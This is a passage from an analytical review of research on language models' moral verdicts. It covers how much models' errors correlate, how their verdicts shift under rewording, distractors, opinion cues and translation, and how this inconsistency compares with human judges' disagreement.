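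In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten models from nine companies made more than 29,000 choices between pairs of acts. From each model's choices, the researchers calculated ratings like those of chess players and averaged them within each of five areas of morality. Sanctity had the lowest average in all ten models. Authority had the highest in eight, and loyalty in the other two. But the preferences behind this shared ranking are slight. Averaged over the models, authority scored 1019 and sanctity 972, a gap at which the higher-rated side would win about 57% of the time on the usual chess scale.

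There seems to be no published comparison of moral verdicts from models released since mid-2026. The nearest is *FaithfulBench* (2026), which measures how far a model's advice upholds the user's professed religion. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.48, GPT-5.6 Terra 0.36 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 0.12. Gemini graded the advice, but a Claude model that graded the same advice produced the same order. So newer models still differ considerably in how they handle a moral subject. However, the benchmark scores advice rather than verdicts on actions, and a developer might reasonably want a higher or lower score.

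### Shared errors and similar answers

On factual questions, where an answer key exists, models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. Some of this agreement is expected, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and some answer keys contain errors. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

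Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions. This task is closer to moral judgment because the standard is human opinion. They subtracted the human ratings from each model's ratings and correlated the differences across models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from quirks in the human ratings, which the researchers supplied themselves.

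Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

*FA* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. This rises to 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26 and 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36.

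Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims, reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one reading method, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Two models both accepted a false claim at similar rates, 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, this rate was slightly higher across families than within them. Choosing models from different companies is therefore a poor way to get independent opinions. Gorbett and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

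The same formula applies to moral verdicts if an "error" means a departure from the human majority. For Machidon and colleagues' three leading models, the figures above give a correlation of about 0.56. The models and questions differ too much to compare this directly with 0.26, but the three models' moral verdicts were far from independent.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that models also converge on open-ended answers. In its best-known example, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor involving time, and the answers reportedly fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and re-examined answers that the original team had shared. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones, but the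 weaver appeared in only 13.6% and 3.3%. Both sets had one dominant metaphor and many rare alternatives. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more general criticism is that the original team's baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. The original team treated two answers as near-duplicates if their similarity score exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt also exceeded 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Neither team collected human answers, but Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did, and it found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

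Studies of moral verdicts need a suitable baseline for the same reason. If two models agree that hitting a pedestrian is wrong, this shows only that both can recognise an easy case. Alpha corrects for chance agreement but not for how easy the cases are. To show that models are unusually alike, researchers have to compare them with people on the same cases, as Machidon and colleagues did.

### Shared internal representations

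Models might converge in their internal representations as well as their answers. According to one hypothesis, large models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because they all learn from data that reflects the same reality. Kim and colleagues cite two findings that fit this hypothesis: researchers have translated the numerical codes that one model assigns to texts into those of another, and different networks show similar patterns of activity at similar depths. If the hypothesis also held for morality, equally good models might all end up with the same concept of wrongness, and underspecification would matter less as models improved.

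The argument that models should converge is weaker for morality than for physical facts. Models trained on different texts should agree about gravity because it works the same way everywhere. Moral opinion varies between places and periods, so two models trained on different texts might accurately represent different moralities. They would converge if people shared an underlying morality, or if the models were trained on the same people's writing.

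Researchers look for moral representations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. Each probe finds a direction in the space of possible activity that separates one kind of text from another. For *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson trained six linear probes to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones, one each for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The six directions were distinct but partly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

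This common component may represent only that a text raises a moral question, rather than wrongness in general, because the probes learned to separate moral text from neutral text. A network can detect that a sentence about surgery raises a moral question without representing surgery as right or wrong. Reblitz-Richardson concludes from a further test on dilemmas that the models represent the conflict between values rather than a verdict. The three models also came from one laboratory, which trained them on comparable text, so similarities between them are weak evidence about models in general. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports separate directions for different areas of morality, arranged much as in human judgment. Models can agree about which area a case belongs to and still give opposite verdicts on it.

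Huang and colleagues provide some evidence of differences between models. They trained probes to detect which ethical theories a model was drawing on as it reasoned. The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen, although many other layers did nearly as well. The researchers then altered the models' activity along a direction associated with sticking to one theory. Before this change, both models were slightly more accurate when they stuck to one theory than when they switched. The intervention widened this gap in Qwen from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points and erased it in Llama. Only the altered models ran in a compressed form, which may account for part of the change. Still, the same kind of information evidently doesn't always play the same role in different models.

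To test directly whether language models share a concept of wrongness, researchers could start with a probe that separates wrong acts from permissible ones in one model. They would then map the probe's direction into a second model's activation space and check whether it predicts that model's verdicts on unfamiliar cases, such as consensual injury. Success across models with different training would be much better evidence of a shared concept than finding separate directions for care and sanctity.

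### Different training and shared training

Underspecification concerns the different models that a single training pipeline could have produced. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 come from different companies, which used different text, human raters and safety training methods. When their verdicts diverge, one of the developers may have deliberately caused the difference. Madur therefore treats differences in safety training as a plausible explanation of the disagreements but doesn't claim to have tested it.

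Differences in training affect whether a model gives a verdict at all. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes 100 items in which values conflict. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to 60 of them with a clarifying question and Llama 3.3 to 42, while none of the other four models did so on more than 5. A survey that accepts only "wrong" or "not wrong" forces Opus to choose a side, so its disagreement with other models may reveal little about how it would otherwise have handled the case.

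General-purpose models may also be answering a different question from Delphi's. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on scenarios in which a person witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. When asked whether reporting the crime is right, every model answered yes in most cases, however close the relationship. The models answered yes much less often when asked whether people do report such crimes, especially for close ties such as family. This gap shows how much the framing matters, although predicting what people do is different from predicting what they would judge right. A model's own verdict may differ from human labels that the model could have predicted.

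These models are also not independent. They were trained on many of the same web pages, and probably on some of the same test questions, since Moral Stories, ETHICS and Social Chemistry were public before companies trained the models. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, which can pass on verdicts as well as phrasing. Such connections are not always public. Kim and colleagues found that two models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two. If ten models condemn the same act, they may therefore have inherited the verdict from a common source, and an equally accurate model without that source might have given a different one.

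Differences in data and safety training add disagreement between current models that retraining a single pipeline would not produce, while shared training text and imitation remove disagreement that a wider range of equally accurate models would show. Researchers could separate these influences by giving several pretrained models the same safety training, giving one pretrained model several kinds of safety training, and repeating every combination with new random seeds. Christian and colleagues did part of this for reward models by holding the preference data fixed and varying the pretrained model. Testing the effect of imitation is harder because it would require at least two models trained on text from separate sources, none of it written by other models.

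## Whether one model gives the same verdict when the same case is told differently

A single model can give inconsistent verdicts. Delphi gave contradictory answers within questionnaires, and Albrecht and colleagues reversed some of GPT-3's verdicts by rewording ETHICS items. Several teams have since measured how often newer models change their verdicts when a case is reworded, padded with irrelevant details or presented in another language.

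### Texts and situations

A trained model is a fixed function from texts to verdicts, or to probabilities of verdicts. A moral concept applies to situations. Someone who asks whether a man was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of tea is asking about what he did, and any accurate description of it should do. If *f*(*t*) is the model's verdict on a text *t*, the model settles how to judge a situation only if

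*f*(*t*₁) = *f*(*t*₂) whenever *t*₁ and *t*₂ describe that same situation.

If a model's verdict changes when the same situation is described differently, the model has no single verdict on that situation, and the one a user gets depends on the words the user happened to choose. A researcher can work around this by averaging over several wordings, as Scherrer and colleagues did with their six question forms. But the researcher, not the model, supplies the averaging rule, and if the verdicts split almost evenly across wordings, a different selection of wordings could reverse the result.

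A model can give the same verdict on every telling of a case without having a determinate concept of wrongness. For example, a model that outputs "wrong" for every text never changes its verdict, but it plainly has no concept of wrongness.

Verdict flips also complicate comparisons between models. Suppose two equally accurate models disagree about a comforting lie, and both change their verdicts when the story is retold in the third person. The models may differ in how they respond to particular phrases rather than in the rules they have learned about lying. Researchers who test only one wording per case cannot tell these two explanations apart.

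### Reddit dilemmas in eleven new versions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how often a rewritten story changes a model's verdict. They collected 2,939 early-2025 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the viewpoint, one to a first-person account without the forum's jargon and the other to a neutral third-person account of "the main person". The other six added a short persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

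Four other models then made 129,156 judgments of the new versions. They could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. Each model had already judged every original post three times, and a flip was any verdict on a new version that differed from that model's majority verdict on the original.

| Model | Originals on which three runs differed | Flips after surface edits | Flips after persuasive cues | Flips after viewpoint changes |
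|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Surface edits seem to change a few verdicts beyond those that would change on a rerun, though not many. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the edits do little beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, since the 7.5% flip rate is below the 8.3% rate of disagreement across repeated runs. But the two rates are measured differently. A post counts towards the 8.3% if any of three runs differed, whereas a flip compares one new judgment with a majority. If a model had a 10% chance of departing from its usual verdict on each run, three runs would differ on 27% of posts, but a new run would contradict the majority on only about 12%. Measured the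 same way as flips, disagreement from repetition alone would probably be roughly 3% to 6%.

Changing the viewpoint has a much larger effect than surface edits. Changing who tells the story altered a model's verdict about 24% of the time. Switching to a different model altered it about 29% of the time, since pairs of models agreed on 63.4% to 77.3% of the original posts. Third-person versions changed the verdict more often (27.3%) than first-person ones (21.3%). In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under surface edits but changed with the viewpoint.

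However, the viewpoint versions came with a different question. The models chose among the forum's own labels, such as "You're the Asshole", for the original posts, but among labels such as "At fault" for the rewritten ones. A person can be at fault for an honest mistake without being an asshole, so some of the 24.3% may be a reasonable response to the new labels. The study can't show how much, because it never changed the viewpoint while keeping the labels the same.

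Flips were most common where the model had at first blamed nobody or everybody, and least common where it had blamed the other party. They were also more common on posts where the model's verdict varied between repeats. This suggests that many unstable cases are close to a boundary between verdicts, where people may well hesitate too. Even so, 58% of the flips caused by rewriting changed whether the model blamed the narrator at all.

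In one case, the narrator's girlfriend gets anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, he tried to talk her out of it, and she felt judged. Three of the four models blamed nobody in the original version. The persuasive version replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four then blamed him. Claude now described him as "paternalistic", although he had done the same thing in both versions.

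### Different ways of asking

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the text of a dilemma fixed and changed how they asked for the verdict. They used 1,200 texts, some original and some rewritten. In the usual arrangement, the model gave a verdict and then explained it. In one alternative, it explained first. In another, the instructions moved into the system prompt, the part of the input where developers normally set a chatbot's behaviour. On original posts, each change altered between 22% and 23% of the verdicts. Over the whole sample, the structured ways of asking agreed with one another 67.6% of the time. The paper's breakdown by model gives higher agreement, between 71% and 78%.

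The researchers say the main source of instability is how the model is asked for a verdict, ahead of any change to the story, but their sampling makes this hard to establish. They chose the 1,200 texts so that each of the four main verdicts was equally common. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and that verdict is the most stable. The sample therefore has a larger share of unstable cases than the full collection, and flip rates would probably be lower on a typical mix of posts.

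A last variant gave the models the dilemma with no instructions. They replied with free-form advice, which another model sorted into the five categories, and 55% of the resulting verdicts differed from the usual ones. Much of that difference may be sorting error, because the sorting model agreed with each of two human raters on only about half of the replies they checked. It did much better at the simpler task of telling whether a reply blamed the narrator. The models put sole blame on the narrator in 38.2% of verdicts when asked for a label, but in only 9.2% when they gave advice. Neither way of asking is obviously a better measure of a model's real judgment.

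Step-by-step reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent across the structured ways of asking. Claude's agreement rose from 77.6% to 78.8% with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek's reasoning model reached 73.0%, compared with 70.8% for the ordinary version.

### Irrelevant stories and expert opinions

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put unrelated material before moral cases without changing the cases themselves. They assembled 60 distractors, half short stories and half images, split equally between pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. The moral case follows, introduced by the word "Later". They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models on MoralChoice, on 500 situations from Delphi's Norm Bank and on 250 Reddit dilemmas.

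On MoralChoice's clear-cut scenarios, adding an unpleasant distractor story barely changed GPT-4.1's choices. Its average probability of choosing the commonsense action fell from 100% with no story to 98.6% after an unpleasant one. The same stories lowered the probability for a small Llama model from 96% to 66%. Neutral stories lowered it to 75%, so most of the drop came from adding any story, whether unpleasant or neutral.

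GPT-4.1 was far less steady on the Norm Bank. Its average probability for "It's wrong" was 55% with no distractor, 61% after a neutral story and 87% after an unpleasant one. Neutral stories moved the probability for a typical situation by 23 percentage points, but the average changed much less because upward and downward shifts mostly cancelled out. These changes in probability do not show exactly how many verdicts flipped, but they do show that the model's disapproval of an everyday act depended partly on the story that came before it, such as an encounter with a drunk.

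Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in two of the small models. A possible explanation comes from the written reasoning of one of these two, Qwen3-4B, which included the possibility, after a story about an untidy roommate, that the user was now in a bad mood. The question in MoralChoice is "Which of the following would you do?", and mood is relevant to predicting what someone will do, even if it's irrelevant to what they ought to do.

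In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) added an opinion about the answer. They turned 2,000 ETHICS cases and 1,000 factual questions into choices between options A and B, and placed a note above each one claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or most respondents favoured one option. Half the notes favoured the benchmark's answer and half the other option. Nine models produced 972,000 responses across all conditions.

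With the most strongly worded notes, the models abandoned a correct factual answer 31.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 40.2% of the time, so they followed good advice more often than bad. On moral questions the two rates were almost equal, at 37.1% and 36.8%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models cannot distinguish helpful moral pressure from misleading pressure.

Their data do not support that conclusion well. Before any note appeared, the models matched the moral labels only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would give. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, although Huang and colleagues found that it matched 76% of commonsense labels in ETHICS. Something may have gone wrong in the conversion to two options. If a model's starting answers are unrelated to the labels, "helpful" and "misleading" notes both simply contradict its first answer, and it should change that answer equally often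 for either kind. The overall reversal rate is still informative. Models reversed more than a third of their moral answers after reading an unsupported claim about what others think, and the rate differed greatly between models, at about 14% for GPT-4o and 65% for GPT-4o-mini.

### Changes that may deserve a new verdict

A model with a determinate moral concept should give the same verdict when only the wording of a case changes, and should sometimes change its verdict when the situation changes. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied additions that psychologists know to affect human judgment. They took 302 of MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios, in which one option breaks a moral rule, and had GPT-4o write up to three variants of each. The variants spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, described the suffering it would relieve,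 or turned a stranger into a relative or friend. For example, a gang's hostages might become "your family".

Sauter and Schirmer averaged 60 answers to each version, spread over Scherrer and colleagues' six question forms, to keep the effects of wording and chance out of the results. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, most by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of the shift did not clearly depend on a model's starting willingness.

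Whether such a shift in verdict is a fault depends on what was added. Making the victim a relative changes the situation, because a duty to one's own child is a standard reason for acting differently. Adding that killing a gang leader will "prevent greater loss of life" may only spell out what a reader had already inferred. A vivid description of screams is even harder to classify.

The researchers also put 20 scenarios to 132 people, each of whom saw one version of a scenario. People's judgments shifted in the same direction as the models', but relationships moved people most (12.2 points) and stated benefits least (8.3 points), whereas most models reacted most strongly to stated benefits. Models that agree with people equally often on the original scenarios can still react differently to the changes. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-8B each matched the human majority on 45% of the originals, but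 when the scenarios described suffering, Qwen's shifts correlated with people's at 0.37 and Llama's at −0.12. This pattern is what we would expect from underspecification, although the two models come from different companies and correlations over at most 20 scenarios are imprecise.

### The same case in another language

A translated case should describe the same situation in different words. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) translated ETHICS and two other sets of moral cases, and gave them to open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The current version of the study covers 13 models. For cases originally in English, a model's verdict on the English version differed from its verdict on the Spanish version 18% of the time, the Russian version 20% of the time and the Chinese version 21% of the time.

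In one case, someone has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking herself. The model accepted this as a fair reason in English but rejected it in Arabic, on the ground that the trainer could no longer train effectively and continuing with her would be pointless. That is a reason for stopping, so the model seems to have misinterpreted what it had to judge. Some differences between languages may therefore come from poor comprehension and have little to do with morality.

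Farid and colleagues argue that translation errors are not the main cause. They also tested the models on a dataset whose scenarios and labels come from speakers of each language. The models still did best in English, scoring 0.75, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. This comparison avoids translation, but it measures how well the models predict the judgments of different groups of people, not whether the models judge the same situation consistently.

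### Picking out the facts that matter

A model must find the morally relevant facts in a text before it can judge the situation described. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested this step separately in *Discerning What Matters*. They had six models and a group of lay people identify the relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information they would want. Nearly 600 other people then compared the responses in pairs without being told to look for a particular verdict.

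On 12 vignettes from published research, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five tasks, and four models did significantly better at identifying relevant features. The researchers then used 12 unpublished scenarios, with the morally loaded language removed and the relevant facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. On these, three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features. The other three models and a group of professional philosophers did about as well as lay people.

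The reversal is moderate. On the study's scale, Claude's response would beat the lay response about 53% of the time on the published vignettes and 41% on the new ones. Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several human responses to each vignette but used each model's first response, which favoured the people in both experiments. The two experiments also used different cases, so the irrelevant detail may not explain the whole change. The published vignettes may have been in the models' training data. A direct test would present each new scenario with and without the irrelevant detail.

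If models do miss relevant facts in a cluttered story, some verdict flips are reading errors. A model might reliably classify a betrayal as wrong whenever it detects one, and change its verdict only because one version of the story makes the betrayal harder to detect.

### When new wording gives the reader new information

Some changes of verdict are reasonable, because a short text leaves out most of a situation and readers have to infer the rest. A sensible reader allows for bias when a narrator describes his own quarrel, but the same events in neutral third-person prose sound like a witness's account. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even their content-preserving versions can change how deliberate an act seems, or how close the people in the story seem to be. Two texts with the same stated facts may support different conclusions about what happened, so a good judge could give them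 different verdicts.

In the tea story, the man can seem open to his girlfriend's complaint if he asks whether he was wrong, and dismissive of it if he declares that he did nothing wrong. This difference matters if the verdict is about his character or his behaviour in the whole quarrel. It matters much less if the verdict is only about his questioning her choice, because he did that before he wrote either sentence.

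Notes about other people's opinions raise a related difficulty. A note that nearly all respondents chose option A is excellent evidence for a model meant to predict the verdict people would give, but much weaker evidence for a model that is supposed to work out what is right.

The studies checked their materials in different ways. Two reviewers read 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten posts and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. But one reviewer found unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, and the two sets overlapped no more than chance would produce. Shaw and colleagues removed extreme stories, such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from ordinary duties, but they accept that no check can show that a story is irrelevant for every purpose. Farid and colleagues had native speakers compare translation tools on a sample, and used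 a language model to check that translations of a case stayed close in meaning. The language model check would catch a change of subject more readily than a slight change in the force of a word like "unreasonable".

A better check is to have people judge both versions. If they give both the same verdict, a model that flips has probably made a mistake, but if their verdicts also change, the wording may have carried information. This check is not conclusive, because people do not always repeat their own verdicts on an unchanged text. Of these studies, only Sauter and Schirmer's collected human verdicts on both the original and altered cases, and it tested additions that might reasonably affect the verdict.

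The appeal to inference is most convincing for changes of viewpoint, which caused the most flips among the rewritten stories. It is hard to apply to a sentence about the weather, and it fails when the story stays the same. Moving nearly identical instructions into the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. The sample had many borderline cases, which may have raised these rates, but the position of the instructions gives no information about who was to blame.

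## How much human judges diverge on the same kinds of case

People who agree about ordinary cases also disagree about unusual ones. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to punch a stranger, but the same people may disagree about whether it is wrong for a son to lie to his dying mother by saying that his brother is well. We don't usually conclude that either side lacks the concept of wrongness. How often models disagree therefore means little unless we also know how often people disagree on the same cases.

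A person may answer the same moral question differently a week later, and two people may hold steady but opposite views. Copies of a model trained with different random seeds differ only by chance, much as one person's answers may change from day to day with mood or tiredness. Models from different companies are more like two people with different upbringings.

### How often people repeat their own verdicts

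Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, studied dilemmas in which someone must sacrifice one thing of value to save another, such as one life to save five. They had 122 adults answer yes or no to five such dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. People's average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66. In two more experiments, with 130 and 327 people, participants who were more utilitarian than others in one context tended to be so in other contexts too.

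Helzer and colleagues see this as strong consistency, but the consistency is in people's averages and their rank relative to others. Someone who approved of three out of five sacrifices in both sessions may have approved of a different three each time.

Moral judgments look less stable when changes are counted case by case. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which 288 participants judged whether someone should sacrifice one person to save others. They rated the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% of participants switched sides, with an average of 14%, and they typically moved by more than half the length of the scale. Few of these changes seem to have come from further thought. People who had changed their verdicts were more likely to change them again in a third session,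 whereas a considered change of mind should last. Only about a fifth of the changes came from people who said that reflection or discussion had changed their minds.

In Boerstler and colleagues' experiments, participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their characteristics to make repeated pairs hard to recognise. The larger of the two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, repeated three easy pairs and three hard ones. On the easy pairs, over 99% of choices favoured the same patient, and individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the hard pairs, between 53% and 72% of choices went to the more popular patient, and individuals gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. In the most evenly split pair, one patient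 would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent, while the other would gain twenty years, had waited three and had no dependents.

If a person gives an answer that is unusual for them 14% of the time, two of their answers to the same case will conflict more often than that, because either one may be the unusual one. Given how much the participants varied, two answers from the same person to a hard pair of patients would conflict about a fifth of the time. People took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, so carelessness is probably not the main cause of the inconsistency. They were also less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards, which the researchers estimated from each participant's other choices.

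*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, had similar results. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants gave an answer that was unusual for them between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the person's two models agreed. Some people had started to consider fewer factors, while others seemed to vary at random. Predictors trained on different sessions would therefore learn slightly different rules, even if each modelled the same person perfectly.

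These rates make some of the models' inconsistency less surprising. Changing the viewpoint reversed about 24% of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit experiment, but people contradict themselves almost as often when they judge the same hard case again on a different day. The comparison is loose because the cases were different and the models had five verdicts to choose from.

Researchers measure verdict flips in models by giving the same model two wordings of a case, so a closer human counterpart would be to show both wordings to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of wording effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They point out that earlier experiments gave each wording to a different group. If half of each group approves, the share of people who would change their verdict on seeing the other wording could be anything from none to all.

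### How often people agree with one another

Machidon and colleagues found that pairs of human annotators gave the same verdict on 88.1% of ETHICS cases, slightly less often than pairs of leading models did. People therefore largely agree on clear everyday cases, and a model that departs from the majority on them is probably predicting badly. The figure is weak evidence of how often people would agree on new or contested cases, because the dataset's creators had already removed cases on which too few workers agreed.

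That filter also lets some contested cases through. If people in general are split 60 to 40 on a case, there is a 42% chance that at least four out of five randomly chosen workers will give the same answer. The case would then enter the dataset with a label that looks like a consensus, and a model would be marked wrong for giving the answer that 40% of people hold.

People who agree on a verdict may still disagree about the reasons for it. In the part of ETHICS about duties and excuses, Machidon and colleagues had annotators also classify the main reason for each verdict as "impossible to fulfil", "irrelevant", "morally right" or "morally wrong". Pairs of annotators chose the same reason only 63% of the time. People who reject an excuse for different reasons may well disagree about a new case in which only one of those reasons applies.

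Agreement is much lower on cases that researchers choose for their difficulty. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas from the DailyDilemmas collection. Pairs of annotators agreed on which action was preferable only 65% to 69% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. They agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described, with a chance-corrected score of 0.92 out of 1. Since the annotators evidently understood the situations similarly, most of their disagreement about what to do was probably moral.

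### The Pluralistic Moral Gap

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on dilemmas ranging from consensus to even division. They used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge whether the narrator was in the wrong, with 51,776 judgments from commenters, about 32 per dilemma. Each dilemma's consensus score is the share of commenters on the larger side, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity.

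GPT-4o-mini rewrote the posts to hide their origin. The researchers kept only the 7.2% that the same model never recognised as coming from the forum in three attempts. They then put each dilemma to ten models, asking each model as many times as there were human judgments, and measured the gap

Δ = |*P*(human) − *P*(model)|

Here *P*(human) is the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable, and *P*(model) is the share of the model's answers in which it rated the behaviour acceptable. The average gap between the two was 0.25 for the GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models, and 0.22 for a "council" that pooled answers from different models.

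The match was good when at least 90% of the commenters agreed, and it worsened steadily as consensus fell. On nearly even splits, the gap reached about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council. If the commenters split exactly in half, a gap of 0.34 means the model gave one verdict 84% of the time. According to the 2025 version of the paper, this dominant verdict was usually "acceptable".

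If two groups of 32 people judged an evenly split dilemma, sampling alone would make their shares differ by about 0.10 on average. The models' gap is about three times that, so the models do not reproduce the division of opinion.

However, the gap would widen on contested cases even for a model that always gave the majority's verdict, so the widening does not show that the models judge those cases badly. Such a model's gap would be 0.05 on a dilemma with 95% consensus and 0.45 on one with 55%. Consensus was spread roughly evenly between 0.5 and 1.0, so its average gap would be about 0.25, the same as the GPT models'. Russo and colleagues' measure is suitable for testing whether a model conveys the range of human opinion, but it cannot distinguish a model that reliably picks the majority side from one that picks the minority side less confidently.

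Another complication is that the commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged rewritten ones. Russo and colleagues checked that readers of both versions understood the main facts the same way, but didn't check whether they would give the same verdicts. Rewriting alone can change a model's verdict, and it might change a person's too.

### A 60/40 split and two confident models

Suppose that 60 out of 100 people call a new case wrong and 40 call it acceptable. Model A gives "wrong" a probability of 99%, and Model B gives "acceptable" a probability of 99%. The two models disagree, as people do, but a user of either one gets a nearly certain answer and no sign that people are divided.

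The penalty used in training shows how poorly each model predicts this group. Over the 100 human verdicts, the average penalty would be 0.67 for a model that gave "wrong" a probability of 60%, 1.85 for Model A and 2.77 for Model B. If the test label is the majority verdict, ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish Model A from the 60% model, because both count as correct.

A developer who trained many copies might find that 60% of them behaved like A and 40% like B. As a group, the copies would match the people exactly, and two randomly chosen copies would disagree 48% of the time, just as two randomly chosen people would. But the developer will normally release only one copy, and if the copies differed only in their random seed, the seed would determine which side of the dispute every user heard.

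Matching the overall rate of disagreement is not enough either. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on five of ten new cases and all agree on the other five.

| Pair | Disagreement on the divided cases | Disagreement on the clear cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 48% | 0% | 24% |
| Two models from group 1 | 48% | 0% | 24% |
| Two models from group 2 | 0% | 48% | 24% |

All three pairs have the same overall rate of disagreement. But models in group 2 disagree about cases that people find clear, such as surgery, and all agree on cases that people dispute. Researchers therefore have to compare disagreement case by case.

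### Do models disagree more than people?

The relevant comparison is between how often two models disagree on new cases and how often two people disagree on the same cases, when the models and people are all equally accurate on ordinary cases. No published study appears to have made this comparison for moral verdicts.

Machidon and colleagues come close to comparing disagreement among people with disagreement among models on contested cases. Their people and models judged the same cases, but those cases came from ETHICS. Russo and colleagues used more contested dilemmas but measured how much models differed from people, not from one another. If their dilemmas are spread evenly across levels of consensus, two randomly chosen commenters would give the same verdict on roughly 67% of them. Pairs of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models agreed on 63% to 77% of other posts from the same forum. These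 figures are no evidence that models disagree much more than people, though the posts differed and the models had more room to disagree because they chose among five verdicts rather than two.

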